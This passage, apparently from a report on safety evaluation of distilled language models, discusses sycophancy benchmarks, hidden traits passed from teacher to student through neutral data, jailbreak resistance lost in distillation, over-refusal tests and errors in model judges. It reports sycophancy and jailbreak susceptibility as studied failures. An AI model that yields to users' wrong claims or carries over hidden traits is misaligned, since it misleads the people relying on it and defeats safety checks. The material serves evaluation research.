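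The training data in that experiment was neutral, so checking it for flattery might not reveal the problem. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) cites a similar earlier finding that students picked up a modified teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits. It also notes that evaluations of distilled models focus on whether skills transfer.

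A small student may give in to a user's wrong claims more often simply because it is less capable. *Check My Work?* (2025) found that more capable models were less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion, perhaps because they could see that it was implausible. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) separates sycophancy from inability on engineering problems. It records whether a model can solve a problem unaided, then shows it a correct solution along with a learner's claim that the solution is wrong. Three open-weight models rejected the correct solution on 34.6% of the problems they had already solved. Their overall scores also counted problems they couldn't solve, which exaggerated the sycophancy of weaker models. A fair comparison of a student and its teacher would therefore use only the problems that both can solve.

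### Three explanations for a loss

A student may behave worse than its teacher because the distillation data contained too few refusals or admissions of ignorance, because a small model can't learn everything its teacher does, or because further training weakened the effects of its earlier safety training. Each cause requires a different remedy and a different comparison to identify it.

| Explanation | Comparison | Result that would support it |
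|---|---|---|
| Missing cases | Distil a raw base model twice, with and without the teacher's refusals and admissions of ignorance | Only the student that saw those cases behaves well |
| Limited capacity | Distil students of several sizes on the same data, including those cases | The loss shrinks as the students get larger |
| Erosion | Fine-tune the student's starting model on the same prompts without the teacher | It loses about as much as the distilled student |

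The first comparison needs a raw base model because it has no safety training to lose. With a chat model, adding refusals to the data might only restore what fine-tuning had removed. The same ambiguity affects the attempt by Zhang and colleagues to make models distilled from R1 safer. They trained the models on about 50,000 more examples, a mix of safety instructions and reasoning. The average share of responsible answers rose from 50.7% to 65.9%, above the 55.6% measured before distillation. The original distillation data may have lacked safety examples, or the new data may have restored safety training that the models had lost. The new safety examples also covered some of the same topics as the benchmark, which may have inflated the gain.

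Budathoki and colleagues' control is the best evidence for erosion, since models trained without a teacher also refused less often after training. Capacity alone can't explain the decline, because each student was the same size before training and refused more often then. *aiXamine* (2026) also supports this, as it found that two distillation methods gave the same starting models markedly different safety profiles.

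Model size may still limit how much extra safety training helps. R1's smallest student gained the least from Zhang and colleagues' training, improving its recognition of risks by 5.3 points. *ThinkSafe* (2026) averages failure rates on three sets of harmful requests and one set of safe ones. After the paper's safety training, R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student still averaged 42.2%, compared with 19.1% for the eight-billion-parameter student. However, the two students came from different model families and had different earlier training, so size may not fully explain the gap.

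A weakness in the teacher may sometimes carry over to its students. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used OpenAI's o1-mini to teach smaller models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training, but the students became less safe. The teacher had failed on 3.1% of the jailbreaks. The paper suggests that distillation amplified this small weakness, but also that the students forgot earlier safety training. Training a same-sized model on the same prompts without o1-mini's answers would help separate these explanations.

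### Which tests would justify the word "aligned"?

If "aligned" means only that people like a model's answers, the chat benchmarks may be enough. A claim that the student is as safe and honest as its teacher needs at least four more tests:

- **Harmful requests**, both in plain form and with jailbreaks.
- **Safe requests that look dangerous**, because a model that refuses everything would pass the first test.
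- **Factual questions**, including some that nobody can answer, with a record of the model's accuracy, its confidence and how often it admits ignorance.
- **Correct answers under pressure**, using problems that both models solve unaided.

The developer should run all four tests on the student, the teacher and the student's starting model. Each test needs an absolute limit as well as a margin, or a student could pass the phishing test by attacking as often as R1 does. The margins must be small because failure rates are often low. But if two models disagree on 5% of XSTest's 250 prompts, the smallest workable margin under Singh's formula is about 3.5 points. R1 refused 4.0% of those prompts, so a student could refuse nearly twice as many and stay within that margin.

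These tests have the same scoring problems as judged chat. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) used GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 to judge tutoring conversations, including some in which GPT-5.2 was the tutor. The final review found 322 sycophantic answers from GPT-5.2, and the GPT-5.2 judge had passed all of them. *SafeSteer* used a simpler method, counting refusals by searching for set phrases, but added a model judge for its teacher because the search missed some refusals and reported false ones.

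Weak models can also look safe. In Zhou and colleagues' policy and cyberattack tests, a response counted as safe if it contained nothing that would help with the harmful request. A student model not capable enough to give useful instructions would therefore score the same as one that refused. Scoring refusals and failed attempts separately would show the difference.

Judge errors matter more when harmful answers are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3% of safe ones. If a teacher gives harmful answers 1% of the time and its student does so 3% of the time, the judge would flag 3.9% of the teacher's answers and 5.6% of the student's. The student's measured rate would be less than one and a half times the teacher's, although its true rate is three times as high.

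Human checks need to include answers that the judges accepted. In the tutoring study, people reviewed 98 answers that both judges had accepted and found that 10 were sycophantic. Reviewing only the answers on which the judges disagreed would have missed all 10.
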